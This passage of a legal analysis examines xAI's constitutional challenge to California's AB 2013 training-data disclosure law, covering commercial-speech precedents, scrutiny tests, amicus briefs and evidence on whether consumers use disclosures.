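The wider definition still has limits. Smith imagined a law requiring social media companies to disclose their managers' political affiliations. Some people would use that information to choose a platform, but he wrote that this couldn't be enough to make the disclosure commercial speech. California therefore can't win just by showing that consumers would like to know about training data.

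### Between hate speech reports and drug price reports

*X Corp.* is xAI's best precedent. In that case, another of Musk's companies, the owner of the social network X, challenged AB 587, a California law on content moderation. The law required large social media companies to tell the attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech or racism, extremism and misinformation. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category. Companies faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

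A district judge refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. California defended the reports as a transparency measure, and Smith asked, "transparency into what?" If a company reports that it treats posts about election fraud as misinformation, it reveals its opinion on a political dispute. He thought it made little difference that companies only had to report existing policies.

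The holding in *X Corp.* covers only the provisions tied to the six categories, though xAI's motion describes the case as one about reports on terms of service and moderation policies in general. The court left open whether California could make companies explain how they respond to users' complaints or how their automated systems enforce the rules. Those provisions are more like AB 2013 because they concern how a product works and don't name a political subject.

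A federal judge has since dismissed X Corp.'s challenge to a New York law on content moderation disclosures, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*. That ruling doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit, but it suggests judges don't all share Smith's view of these reports.

*Stolfi* is California's best precedent. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that Oregon's drug price reports were commercial speech because they gave buyers economic information about particular products. The majority contrasted a manufacturer's distribution costs, which mean little apart from its sales, with hate speech, which is a subject of public debate regardless of any sale.

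Judge Bea agreed that Oregon could probably require manufacturers to disclose basic facts such as list prices. He dissented over requiring them to disclose their reasons for raising prices, which he saw as opinions. The majority replied that a company can report, as historical fact, which factors it considered. Oregon had told the court that it would accept an answer as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return."

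Most of AB 2013 resembles the Oregon law. The number of tokens in a dataset and the dates when a company collected it are facts about a product, and the developer describes them in its own words. But for two of the twelve topics, the developer must give something closer to reasons: how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why it cleaned them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says xAI emphasizes both on appeal, and answers that there is no controversy about why developers clean data.

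That is usually true, since deleting duplicate court opinions isn't controversial. But a developer might remove thousands of articles because it considered them racist or thought they would give its model a left-wing bias. An honest explanation would then reveal a view much like those in *X Corp.* The developer could probably avoid the problem by writing that it cleaned the data to improve accuracy, as OpenAI did. If California rejected that answer and demanded the political reason, the developer would have a good First Amendment argument. xAI hasn't shown that it is in this position.

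xAI could also argue that training data matters to many people who aren't customers. The illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings may have no interest in subscribing to it. Artists and unions supported AB 2013 for reasons that had little to do with choosing a chatbot, and the use of copyrighted work in AI is a public controversy in its own right. This makes it harder to say that the summary has no meaning outside a sale.

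The argument has some force, but drug prices are controversial too. The majority in *Stolfi* relied on earlier Supreme Court decisions holding that a company can't turn an advertisement into fully protected speech by linking its product to a public debate. By the same reasoning, a statement that a model was trained on copyrighted books can inform buyers even if it interests novelists more.

The secrecy of xAI's data has little bearing on whether the summary is commercial speech. In *Stolfi*, the court noted that PhRMA had cited no authority for considering confidentiality in the First Amendment analysis.

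### Testing the distinction

To illustrate both precedents, this table gives two versions of each disclosure, one requiring facts about a product and the other requiring the company's opinion on a disputed question. The wording is invented.

| Disclosure | Asks for facts | Asks for an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient label | Does this cereal contain palm oil? | Is it ethical to use palm oil? |
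| Drug price report | Which costs rose before you raised the price? | Is the new price fair? |
| Content moderation report | How can users appeal when you remove a post? | What counts as hate speech? |
| Training data summary | Did you train on social media posts? | Which of your sources are politically biased? |

Most of the questions in the middle column are safe for a state to ask, although the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on the one about appeals. Courts would probably apply strict scrutiny to a law that asks those in the right-hand column.

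A company can disclose an unwelcome fact without expressing an opinion about it. A cereal company may believe that the public worries too much about palm oil, but listing it on the label doesn't commit the company to the opposite view. Shoppers know that the government chose what goes on the label. The majority in *Stolfi* made this point about nutrition labels and added that a company remains free to publish its own message. xAI could likewise post its summary next to a statement that users can learn almost nothing about a model's quality from its training data.

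The price report is closer to the line between fact and opinion because asking which costs rose can become a demand that the manufacturer justify its price. A manufacturer that had simply decided it could charge more would find the question uncomfortable, but under the majority's reasoning, that discomfort doesn't make the answer an opinion.

AB 2013's questions belong in the middle column, though there is some doubt about the two that concern purpose. At the February hearing, xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing that it was a trade secret, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. That comparison makes it harder for xAI to argue that the summary is a different kind of speech from a label, although a company can consistently say both that its recipe is secret and that it shouldn't have to print it.

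### xAI's viewpoint argument

xAI also argues that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint. This would be a more serious defect than being content-based, since disclosure laws usually have to name a subject. The argument has two parts.

The first argument relies on the exemptions for systems used only for security or aircraft, and for certain national security systems. xAI says California has decided that the training data behind those systems is important enough to keep secret, but the data behind a creative writing model isn't. It calls the exemptions "proxies for viewpoint discrimination" and cites *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a case about billboards.

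The viewpoint-discrimination argument is weak because the exemptions depend on a system's use or customer, not on anyone's opinion. If one company makes a conservative novel-writing model and another makes a progressive one, both have to publish a summary. In *City of Austin*, the Supreme Court warned that a state might use a rule about a sign's purpose to disguise a rule about its subject. That warning could help xAI show that AB 2013 is content-based, but not that it discriminates by viewpoint. The Court also found the city's distinction neutral on its face.

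xAI also says that California is indirectly trying to change Grok's answers by exposing the training data the model draws on to produce them. As evidence, it cites a Senate staff analysis, which describes the documentation as helping to "identify and mitigate biases" and refers elsewhere to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases."

Bernal was not persuaded. He pointed out that the phrase about data "riddled" with biases came from the California Labor Federation's arguments for the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself. He also found nothing in the text to suggest that California wanted to influence models' outputs or planned to censor them. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes his example of someone who wants to know whether a model trained on certain medical data, to judge whether it is reliable enough for their purposes. He saw nothing political in that. Some people might avoid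 a model because they thought its data was politically slanted, but he thought consumers were entitled to do so.

His reply about the Labor Federation doesn't address xAI's other quotation, which appears several pages earlier in the analysis. But "bias" in AI often has nothing to do with party politics. A skin cancer model trained on few photographs of dark skin is biased, and a hospital would want to know that. Even if some legislators hoped to push chatbots toward particular opinions, xAI would have trouble relying on their motives. Smith wrote in *X Corp.* that whether officials intended to pressure companies into changing their policies played no role in deciding that facial challenge.

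xAI relies instead on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court did consider a legislature's purpose. Vermont had restricted drug companies' use of data about doctors' prescriptions, and its legislature had written findings into the law complaining that drug marketing was one-sided. xAI's own motion acknowledges that AB 2013 "lacks a statement of purpose."

xAI's argument might be stronger if it left out legislators' motives. Choosing a model's training data is a little like choosing what goes into an encyclopedia, and the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the First Amendment protects some decisions about compiling other people's speech. A law that made encyclopedia editors explain why they had rejected certain sources would be troubling. But AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose rejected sources, and a general description of the accepted ones reveals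 little editorial judgment. xAI would also have to show that Grok's answers express xAI's choices as an encyclopedia expresses its editors' choices.

### Bernal's ruling and the arguments on appeal

Bernal held that xAI had not shown it was likely to prove that AB 2013 regulates noncommercial speech. He reasoned that the law gives people information they need to decide whether to use a model or rely on its answers when other models are available.

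According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI makes four arguments against this conclusion on appeal.

xAI starts with a narrow definition of commercial speech as speech that only proposes a transaction, citing *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a case about mushroom advertising. The group points out that xAI left out the important word "usually", which the Supreme Court used when it wrote that commercial speech is "usually" defined that way. The Ninth Circuit has quoted the full phrase and treats the definition as a starting point.

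xAI also says that Bernal shouldn't have relied on *Stolfi*, because Oregon's manufacturers reported to a state agency while AB 2013 makes developers speak to the public themselves. The distinction is real. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court suggested that North Carolina could collect the fundraisers' figures and publish them itself, which would spare them from delivering an unwelcome message in the middle of an appeal for money. The majority in *Stolfi* thought that courts perhaps shouldn't presume strict scrutiny for reports to an agency at all. California can't use that suggestion to defend AB 2013.

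But the court didn't decide *Stolfi* on that basis. It assumed that Oregon's law would face strict scrutiny unless the reports were commercial speech, and then held that they were. Bernal asked the same question about AB 2013. The summary is also addressed directly to potential customers, which makes it closer to ordinary commercial speech than a form filed with a regulator. AB 2013 is less intrusive than the law in *Riley*, because developers can put the summary on a separate web page rather than in their models' answers.

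The third argument, the comparison with *X Corp.*, depends mostly on whether the purpose topics require opinions. Finally, xAI says it has no economic motive to publish the summary. Tobacco companies have no economic motive to print health warnings either, and a law that only required companies to say what they already wanted to say would be pointless. The majority in *Stolfi* listed several warnings and labels that courts had treated as commercial speech even though they hurt sales.

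xAI may get help from the Supreme Court. PhRMA has asked the justices to review the speech ruling in *Stolfi* as well as the takings ruling. It objects particularly to making companies write "narrative justifications" for their prices. If the justices rejected that requirement, xAI could use the decision against AB 2013's purpose topics, but it would help less with sizes and dates. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that the classification doesn't depend on *Stolfi* anyway, because earlier Ninth Circuit decisions on phones and sugary drinks support it.

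### The climate disclosure ruling

On 9 November 2026, nine days before the argument in xAI's case, the Ninth Circuit decided an appeal about two other California disclosure laws. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation, had sued to block them (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). One, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

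According to *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the court divided the requirements into commercial and noncommercial speech.

| Requirement | What companies report | Classification | Likely constitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253, Scope 1 | Emissions from sources they own or control | Commercial | Yes |
| SB 253, Scope 2 | Emissions from electricity, heating and similar energy they buy | Commercial | Yes |
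| SB 253, Scope 3 | Other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers | Not commercial | No |
| SB 261 | Climate-related financial risks | Not commercial | No |

Like Bernal's order, this was only a ruling on a preliminary injunction. The Chamber called the decision a victory, while Bonta's office stood by the laws, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The panel in xAI's case will ordinarily have to follow the legal reasoning in both this decision and *Stolfi*.

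The ruling on Scopes 1 and 2 helps California. A report of a factory's emissions doesn't propose a sale, and the state wanted the figures partly for investors. If that report counts as commercial speech, a summary of the data used to train a chatbot should too, since it tells customers about the product they are using.

xAI could try to compare its summary to the requirements that failed. The court put Scope 3 outside commercial speech because it concerned other people's conduct. A company would have had to collect figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages. Much of xAI's training data also came from other people, and it can't know who owns every page it copied from the web.

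But a developer has the datasets it trained on, and AB 2013 requires it to disclose their "sources or owners," so a developer that doesn't know the owners can describe the sources. Scope 2 emissions are a better comparison. A power station produces the emissions from the electricity a factory buys, but the court still treated the factory's report of them as commercial speech. A developer that licenses a collection of legal briefs likewise buys an input from someone else and uses it in its own business.

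The ruling on SB 261 is of limited use to xAI. SB 261 required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategies. Morrison Foerster explains that the court contrasted these judgments with factual reports of past emissions. AB 2013 requires disclosures almost entirely about the past. xAI's best comparison is again with the purpose topics, but these only require a developer to explain its own choices. It doesn't have to predict how its model will affect society or give an opinion on whether AI companies should train on other people's work.

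## Which First Amendment test applies and whether the law passes

If the Ninth Circuit agrees that a training data summary is commercial speech, it still has to choose between an intermediate test and a lenient one. If it disagrees, AB 2013 faces strict scrutiny. Bernal used the intermediate test. According to Transformer, xAI is asking the appeals court for strict scrutiny, and California is asking for the most lenient standard.

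### The three tests

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. The law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored, which means the state must use a less restrictive law if one would work as well. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive this test.

The intermediate test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned electric utilities from running advertisements that encouraged people to use more power. If commercial speech concerns a lawful activity and isn't misleading, courts ask three questions:

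1. Is the state's interest substantial?
2. Does the law directly advance that interest?
3. Is the law more extensive than necessary?

New York had a good reason for its ban, which did reduce demand for electricity, but the Supreme Court struck it down because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances that could have saved energy. The Court later clarified in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989) that the test requires a reasonable fit between a law and its goal rather than the least restrictive law possible. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), it held that a state must show that the harm is real and that the law will reduce it "to a material degree."

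The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs, because an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact of that kind. A state can therefore require a commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial state interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

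### How AB 2013 fares under each

| | Strict scrutiny | *Central Hudson* | *Zauderer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest the state needs | Compelling | Substantial | Substantial, which in the Ninth Circuit means more than trivial |
| Is informing AI users enough? | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| How the law must serve it | Effectively | Directly and materially | Reasonable relationship |
| Does AB 2013? | Doubtful | Unclear without more evidence | Probably |
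| Limit on what the law can demand | No less restrictive law would work | Reasonable fit | No undue burden |
| Does AB 2013 stay within it? | Probably not | Unclear, partly because it has no trade secret exception | Probably |
| Likely result | California loses | Either side could win | California wins |

Under strict scrutiny, California would have trouble showing that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Helping people choose a chatbot is useful, but courts seldom call that sort of interest compelling. Preventing the sexual abuse of children is a compelling interest, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) relies on it in its brief, but none of the law's twelve topics mentions abuse images. California also had less restrictive options. It could have let developers redact trade secrets, as it did in SB 53, or collected the summaries and published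 them itself.

In *X Corp.*, Smith suggested a narrower version of the content moderation law, under which a company would disclose whether it moderated certain categories of speech without having to define them. The equivalent change to AB 2013 would remove the questions about purpose.

California would have a much stronger case under *Zauderer*. Bernal wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy most of the test. States usually meet the rest easily. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), a case about country-of-origin labels, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., thought it self-evident that a disclosure rule advances the goal of informing consumers about a product. The government still needed an adequate reason to inform them.

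Under *Central Hudson*, the result depends on evidence that neither side has produced yet. xAI therefore came as close to winning as it did largely because of the test Bernal chose.

### Why Bernal chose Central Hudson

Bernal reasoned that the Supreme Court had made only limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and that AB 2013 was "even further afield" from *Zauderer* itself. He cited *Milavetz v. United States* (2010), where the Court mentioned that it had once applied *Central Hudson* to advertising that wasn't inherently misleading.

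*Milavetz* supports him less than it seems to. The earlier case it mentioned, *In re R.M.J.* (1982), concerned Missouri rules that restricted the words lawyers could use in advertisements. *Milavetz* was about a federal law that required some bankruptcy lawyers to add information to their advertisements, and the Court applied *Zauderer* and upheld the requirement. AB 2013 also requires speech rather than restricting it. Still, the advertisements in *Milavetz* could have misled people about the cost of getting out of debt, whereas California isn't trying to correct anything xAI has said about Grok.

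Ninth Circuit precedent is a bigger problem for Bernal's choice. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the case about radio waves from phones, the court decided that *Zauderer* applies even when the state isn't trying to prevent deception. It had reached that conclusion two years earlier, and it reached it again after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *NIFLA*. A larger panel also adopted this rule in *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019). District judges in California have to follow these decisions.

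Bernal had a recent example to follow in *Stolfi*, where the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to Oregon's drug price reporting law and upheld it. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that some courts start with *Central Hudson* to avoid deciding how far *Zauderer* reaches. A law that passes *Central Hudson*, the harder test, would also pass *Zauderer*, so the court doesn't need to decide which one applies. But Bernal wasn't sure that AB 2013 would pass *Central Hudson*, so he couldn't avoid the question that way.

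The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a sentence from the order in which Bernal wrote that xAI had proposed *Zauderer* as the appropriate standard. This is probably a slip, perhaps "plaintiff" for "defendant." In its January motion, xAI asked for strict scrutiny and argued that the law would fail any heightened test, and the motion's table of authorities doesn't list *Zauderer*. Three weeks after the ruling, xAI told the Supreme Court that the justices had never applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

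xAI may have discussed the test in its reply or at the hearing. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says the company has since "dropped its arguments" that the disclosures are controversial and not factual. Those would be reasons for the law to fail *Zauderer*, so they don't suggest that xAI wanted that test. The mistake didn't affect the result, because Bernal rejected *Zauderer* anyway.

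### xAI's argument that neither lower test applies

xAI argues that *Zauderer* covers only corrections to misleading advertising that a company has chosen to run, and that *Central Hudson* covers only restrictions on commercial speech. On this view, AB 2013 falls under neither test because it makes companies speak when they would rather say nothing, so strict scrutiny applies even if the speech is commercial. xAI made this argument about Oregon's law, in its brief supporting PhRMA, but it would apply equally to California's.

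The Supreme Court has never clearly settled the question. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), it refused to apply *Zauderer* to a law that made mushroom growers pay for advertising, partly because the payments weren't necessary to prevent deception. But that law made growers fund a message that some of them disagreed with. It didn't require them to disclose facts about their own mushrooms.

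xAI's theory would also endanger many familiar laws. A food company has to list its ingredients whether or not it advertises. xAI concedes in a footnote that health and safety warnings might be an exception because of their long history, but a list of ingredients isn't always a warning, and neither is a country-of-origin label. It would be strange if a state needed a compelling interest to make a company print where its beef came from.

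Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court cited *Zauderer* when describing how to analyze disclosure rules for social media companies, and those rules didn't concern misleading advertising. The citation is useful to California, but the Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding which test governed.

### The amicus briefs

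Outside groups have mostly supported California. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often sues the government over restrictions on speech, filed a brief for the state on 22 July. The institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products circulate (summarized in its *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). It also objects to letting the companies that build AI systems decide what the public can know about them.

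Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed the same day, together with 18 organizations and ten individuals, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the National Association of Voice Actors, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The group asks the Ninth Circuit to affirm Bernal's order and also to make clear that *Zauderer* is the right test and that AB 2013 passes it.

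The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined another brief for California, written by a coalition concerned with data integrity. CAIDP filed jointly with the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a group of AI researchers. CAIDP also expected briefs from the Center for Investigative Reporting and from a New York University law clinic representing intellectual property scholars.

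There don't seem to be any public reports of an amicus brief supporting xAI. Under the federal rules, such a brief would have been due a week after xAI's brief in May.

Some of the arguments made in support of California could help xAI. The Knight Institute wants people to make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers, and Open Markets wants democratic oversight of AI companies. The more California relies on these goals, the more AB 2013 looks like a law about public debate, and the easier it is for xAI to argue that the summary isn't commercial speech. California's own brief is more cautious. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state emphasized "important factual information" that would help consumers choose between AI systems.

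### Whether the disclosures are factual, uncontroversial and easy to make

If the Ninth Circuit applies *Zauderer*, it has to decide whether the required information is purely factual and uncontroversial. Most of the twelve topics are plainly factual, so any dispute would mostly be about whether the information is controversial.

Ninth Circuit decisions show what counts as controversial:

- The court upheld Berkeley's phone notice, despite disagreement about the dangers of radio waves, because it didn't force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy.
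- It blocked California's cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in many cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk to humans.
- It blocked similar warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate for the same reason.

The glyphosate warning would have made companies endorse one side of a scientific dispute. AB 2013 doesn't put xAI in that position. Its copyright disclosure comes closest, because judges disagree about when AI companies can train on protected work without permission. But on that topic the law only requires developers to say whether their data is protected, which is usually easy to determine. A developer can say that its datasets include copyrighted novels and still maintain that training on them was fair use.

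The purpose of a disclosure can also matter, even if judges don't say so openly. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that simply explain how it works. If they are right, this would help California defend AB 2013, because the law doesn't require xAI to warn anyone about Grok.

xAI might find it harder than it expects to prove that the law is unduly burdensome. Under an established definition, a disclosure is unduly burdensome if it "effectively rules out" the speech it accompanies. The district judge in *X Corp.* used that definition in a 2023 order, which Smith and his colleagues later reversed on other grounds. In *American Beverage*, for example, San Francisco required health warnings to fill a fifth of each advertisement for sugary drinks. The Ninth Circuit held that this was too much because the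 city's own evidence indicated that a smaller warning would work. By contrast, a training data summary takes up no space in xAI's advertisements or in Grok's answers.

xAI's complaint describes the burden as "onerous and economically devastating." Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that investors recently valued the company at $250 billion. This is a fair reply to the claim of devastation, but the cost of compliance is mostly beside the point, because courts look for a burden on speech. xAI did suggest one in its motion, where it argued that developers might stop using datasets that California could consider biased. It didn't say that it had dropped any itself.

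Even under the lenient test, California must prove that the law isn't unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court put that burden of proof on the state in *NIFLA*, where it also rejected a notice for unlicensed clinics because the state's justification was "purely hypothetical." The Knight Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology both stress that xAI hasn't shown an undue burden, but California can't simply point to gaps in xAI's evidence.

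### What California hopes to achieve

The state's main argument is that people need information about training data to compare AI products. The argument is strongest for specialized products. A law firm choosing between two legal models would want to know if one had been trained mostly on federal cases, and when the developer had stopped collecting them, so that it could check whether the training data included the latest decisions.

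Business customers probably have the most to gain. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology gives the examples of financial advisers, who have to explain their recommendations to clients, and companies that could be liable if an AI tool infringed copyright or mishandled medical records. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all offered to protect some customers against copyright claims, which suggests that customers worry about the training data, but those protected also have less need for a public summary. Large companies can often negotiate for more information than AB 2013 would give them, but small ones usually can't.

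Another interest is finding gaps and biases in training data. The group describes a traffic model that was trained only on weekday commutes and so predicts weekend traffic badly. A summary that described the data as "weekday traffic" could reveal this problem, but AB 2013 doesn't clearly stop a developer from writing only "traffic data," which would not reveal it.

Legislators also wanted to protect privacy and copyright. Models sometimes reproduce email addresses or long passages from their training data, so people have reason to want to know what the data contains. But when a developer says that personal information "may be present," people still can't tell whether theirs is. Copyright owners benefit a little more, because they can use the sources and dates to decide whether to investigate further.

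The group's claims about public health are less convincing. It argues that people should know whether developers trained their models on data associated with suicidal thoughts or "AI psychosis." But a developer could answer all twelve of AB 2013's questions without mentioning such data.

### Why curiosity isn't enough

A state can't require a company to disclose something merely because people would like to know it. The best-known case is *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), about a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Federal regulators had found no significant difference between this milk and any other, and Vermont didn't claim that the hormone was dangerous. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that consumer curiosity alone couldn't justify requiring even an accurate label.

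The court worried that states could otherwise make manufacturers disclose anything about how they worked. xAI has the same worry about *Stolfi*, and told the Supreme Court that consumers would love to know how Hermès chooses who can buy a Birkin bag and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs.

AB 2013 is easier to defend than Vermont's milk-labeling law. Treating a cow with the hormone didn't noticeably change its milk, but training data changes what a model can do. A model trained on hardly any Spanish will write bad Spanish. In 2001, when the Second Circuit upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for lamps containing mercury, it limited its *Amestoy* decision to laws whose only purpose is to satisfy curiosity.

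Some of the twelve topics are closer to the milk label, though. To defend requiring developers to disclose when they first used a dataset, for example, California might have to argue that the date is useful to copyright owners.

How California describes its interest also matters. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state claimed "an important governmental interest" in giving the public transparency. If transparency is itself the goal, any disclosure achieves it, and the test does little to limit disclosure laws. Bernal seemed aware of this when he wrote that litigation might show that the state's interests were "not limited to transparency for its own sake." California's argument is stronger when it explains what people can do with the information, as Oregon did in *Stolfi* when it argued that its reports would help drug purchasers negotiate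 better prices.

### Test results or training data

xAI says consumers care about how well a model performs, and that results from developers or independent testers would tell them much more than a list of datasets. It publishes its own results in documents called model cards. xAI argues that AB 2013 looks at the wrong end of the process, because it covers what goes into a model instead of what comes out.

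This is right for many users. Someone who wants help with algebra should look at how often a model gets algebra right. But they can't learn from test results whether the developer trained the model on private messages or pirated textbooks.

The results can also mislead if the model was trained on the test questions, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination. Suppose our legal developer trains its model on old bar exams and then announces that it scored 95 percent on one of them. CAIDP and the AI researchers list benchmark contamination in their brief and argue that people can't reliably detect such problems "from model outputs alone," as quoted by MLex. A summary that mentioned old bar exams would give readers a reason to doubt the score, but one that mentioned only "legal texts" would not.

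xAI describes the law as requiring "an exhaustive list of the raw datasets," which would indeed be useless to most people. But AB 2013 asks for a high-level summary. xAI is on firmer ground when it objects to the law's coverage of every model released since 2022, including models that few people still use. Some old models do remain available. xAI published Grok-1's parameters in March 2024, for instance, so anyone can still download that model and build on it. The extra work is also modest, since xAI covered eight models in one short notice. A court that requires only a reasonable fit might accept this.

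The lack of a trade secret exception is a more serious weakness. The law looks broader than necessary because California could have exempted trade secrets and still given consumers nearly all the information that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose. The state can reply, as it does to the takings claim, that high-level descriptions don't expose secrets.

This reply creates a problem for California under *Central Hudson*. If descriptions as general as "public internet data" satisfy the law, it threatens few secrets but gives consumers very little information. Requiring enough detail to expose gaps in the data or contaminated tests would help consumers more, but it would also strengthen xAI's objections. California needs to persuade the court that some intermediate level of detail is useful to consumers and mostly useless to rivals. "Court opinions from all 50 states, collected up to June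 2025" might be one example. The notices companies have published are closer to the general descriptions that give consumers little information.

### Evidence about who uses disclosures

xAI invited Bernal's reply that its argument "strains credulity" by questioning whether information about training data had any value to consumers at all. But if one customer in a million finds a summary helpful, that hardly shows that the law makes a material difference, and Bernal left xAI free to prove that the summaries have "limited utility" for important decisions.

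California may not need a study of AB 2013 itself. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Supreme Court said states could rely on evidence from other places, or in some cases on history, consensus and "simple common sense." Research on other disclosures is therefore relevant, but its results are mixed.

Evidence on online contracts, which resemble AB 2013 notices in form, is discouraging for California. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read very little of it. There is no obvious reason to expect more interest in a training data summary, especially one at the end of a document about bioweapons and cyberattacks.

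Simple labels at the point of sale might do better, but the evidence for them can also be fragile. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader used better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found the same apparent effect in neighboring counties that hadn't changed their grading. They traced it to a large salmonella outbreak before the grades began.

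Disclosure can also work by changing what companies do. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin, Shulkin and colleagues, 2019), which combined the results of 60 studies, found that labels reduced the calories people consumed by about 7 percent but reduced the trans fat in products by about 64 percent. Manufacturers apparently chose to change their recipes rather than disclose high amounts of trans fat. An AI developer might similarly license more of its data if it had to disclose how much it had taken without permission. But AB 2013 doesn't require that figure, so it puts less pressure on developers. California would also have to be careful with this argument, since xAI already accuses it of trying to influence what goes into Grok.

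Studies of AI documentation suggest that experts use it when it contains enough detail. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, deliberately gave 23 engineers a dataset with ethical problems. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, a structured description of the data and how its creators had collected it. These engineers consulted it and mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The sample was small, though, and a datasheet is far more detailed than the notices AB 2013 requires.

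In *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (2024), Liang and colleagues examined the model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads tended to increase afterward. Most people who download models there are developers, who are more likely to read documentation than someone who opens Grok on a phone. The cards also described much more than training data, so the study can't show that the data section caused the increase.

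Outside researchers may be California's best answer to the problem that few customers read notices. After Stability AI trained its image generator on the public dataset LAION-5B, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset and found more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites his 2023 study as a reason for the law. Parents benefited from his work without reading about datasets themselves. But Thiel could search LAION-5B only because he knew its name and could get the data, and none of the three California notices compared earlier names a dataset.

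If the case returns to Bernal, both sides could gather better evidence than this. xAI could ask volunteers to choose between two chatbots, show half of them the companies' AB 2013 notices, and test whether the notices affect their choices. California could ask hospitals, law firms and journalists whether they consulted the notices and what they learned. Because the current notices contain so little, the results would probably favor xAI.

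## Whether the law is too vague to obey

Developers have disclosed so little in their published notices partly because nobody has told them how much AB 2013 requires. xAI's third claim is that this uncertainty makes the law unconstitutional. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause bars a state from punishing people for disobeying a law they couldn't reasonably understand.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

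A law can be too vague in two ways. It may fail to give people fair notice of what they must do, or it may be so loose that officials can enforce it against whomever they like.

xAI cites *FCC v. Fox* (2012), a case over broadcasts by Fox and ABC that contained a few swear words and a few seconds of nudity. The federal regulator tolerated such brief lapses when the broadcasts aired, but it then changed its policy and declared the earlier broadcasts indecent. The Supreme Court set those rulings aside because the broadcasters had no fair notice that such brief material could be found indecent.

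Arbitrary enforcement is a greater danger when many officials can sue, as they can under AB 2013. A district attorney who disliked a company could find fault with its notice and ignore a similar one from its competitor. xAI might worry about this more than most companies because, as Jones Walker noted, the attorney general's office is also investigating it over sexually explicit images of people who hadn't consented. There is no sign that Bonta has used AB 2013 to pressure the company.

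Courts demand more clarity from laws that affect speech. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down loyalty oaths for teachers in Washington State, partly because careful teachers would avoid saying anything that might violate them. A vague disclosure law instead leads cautious companies to say too much, and xAI argues that developers may publish more than AB 2013 requires.

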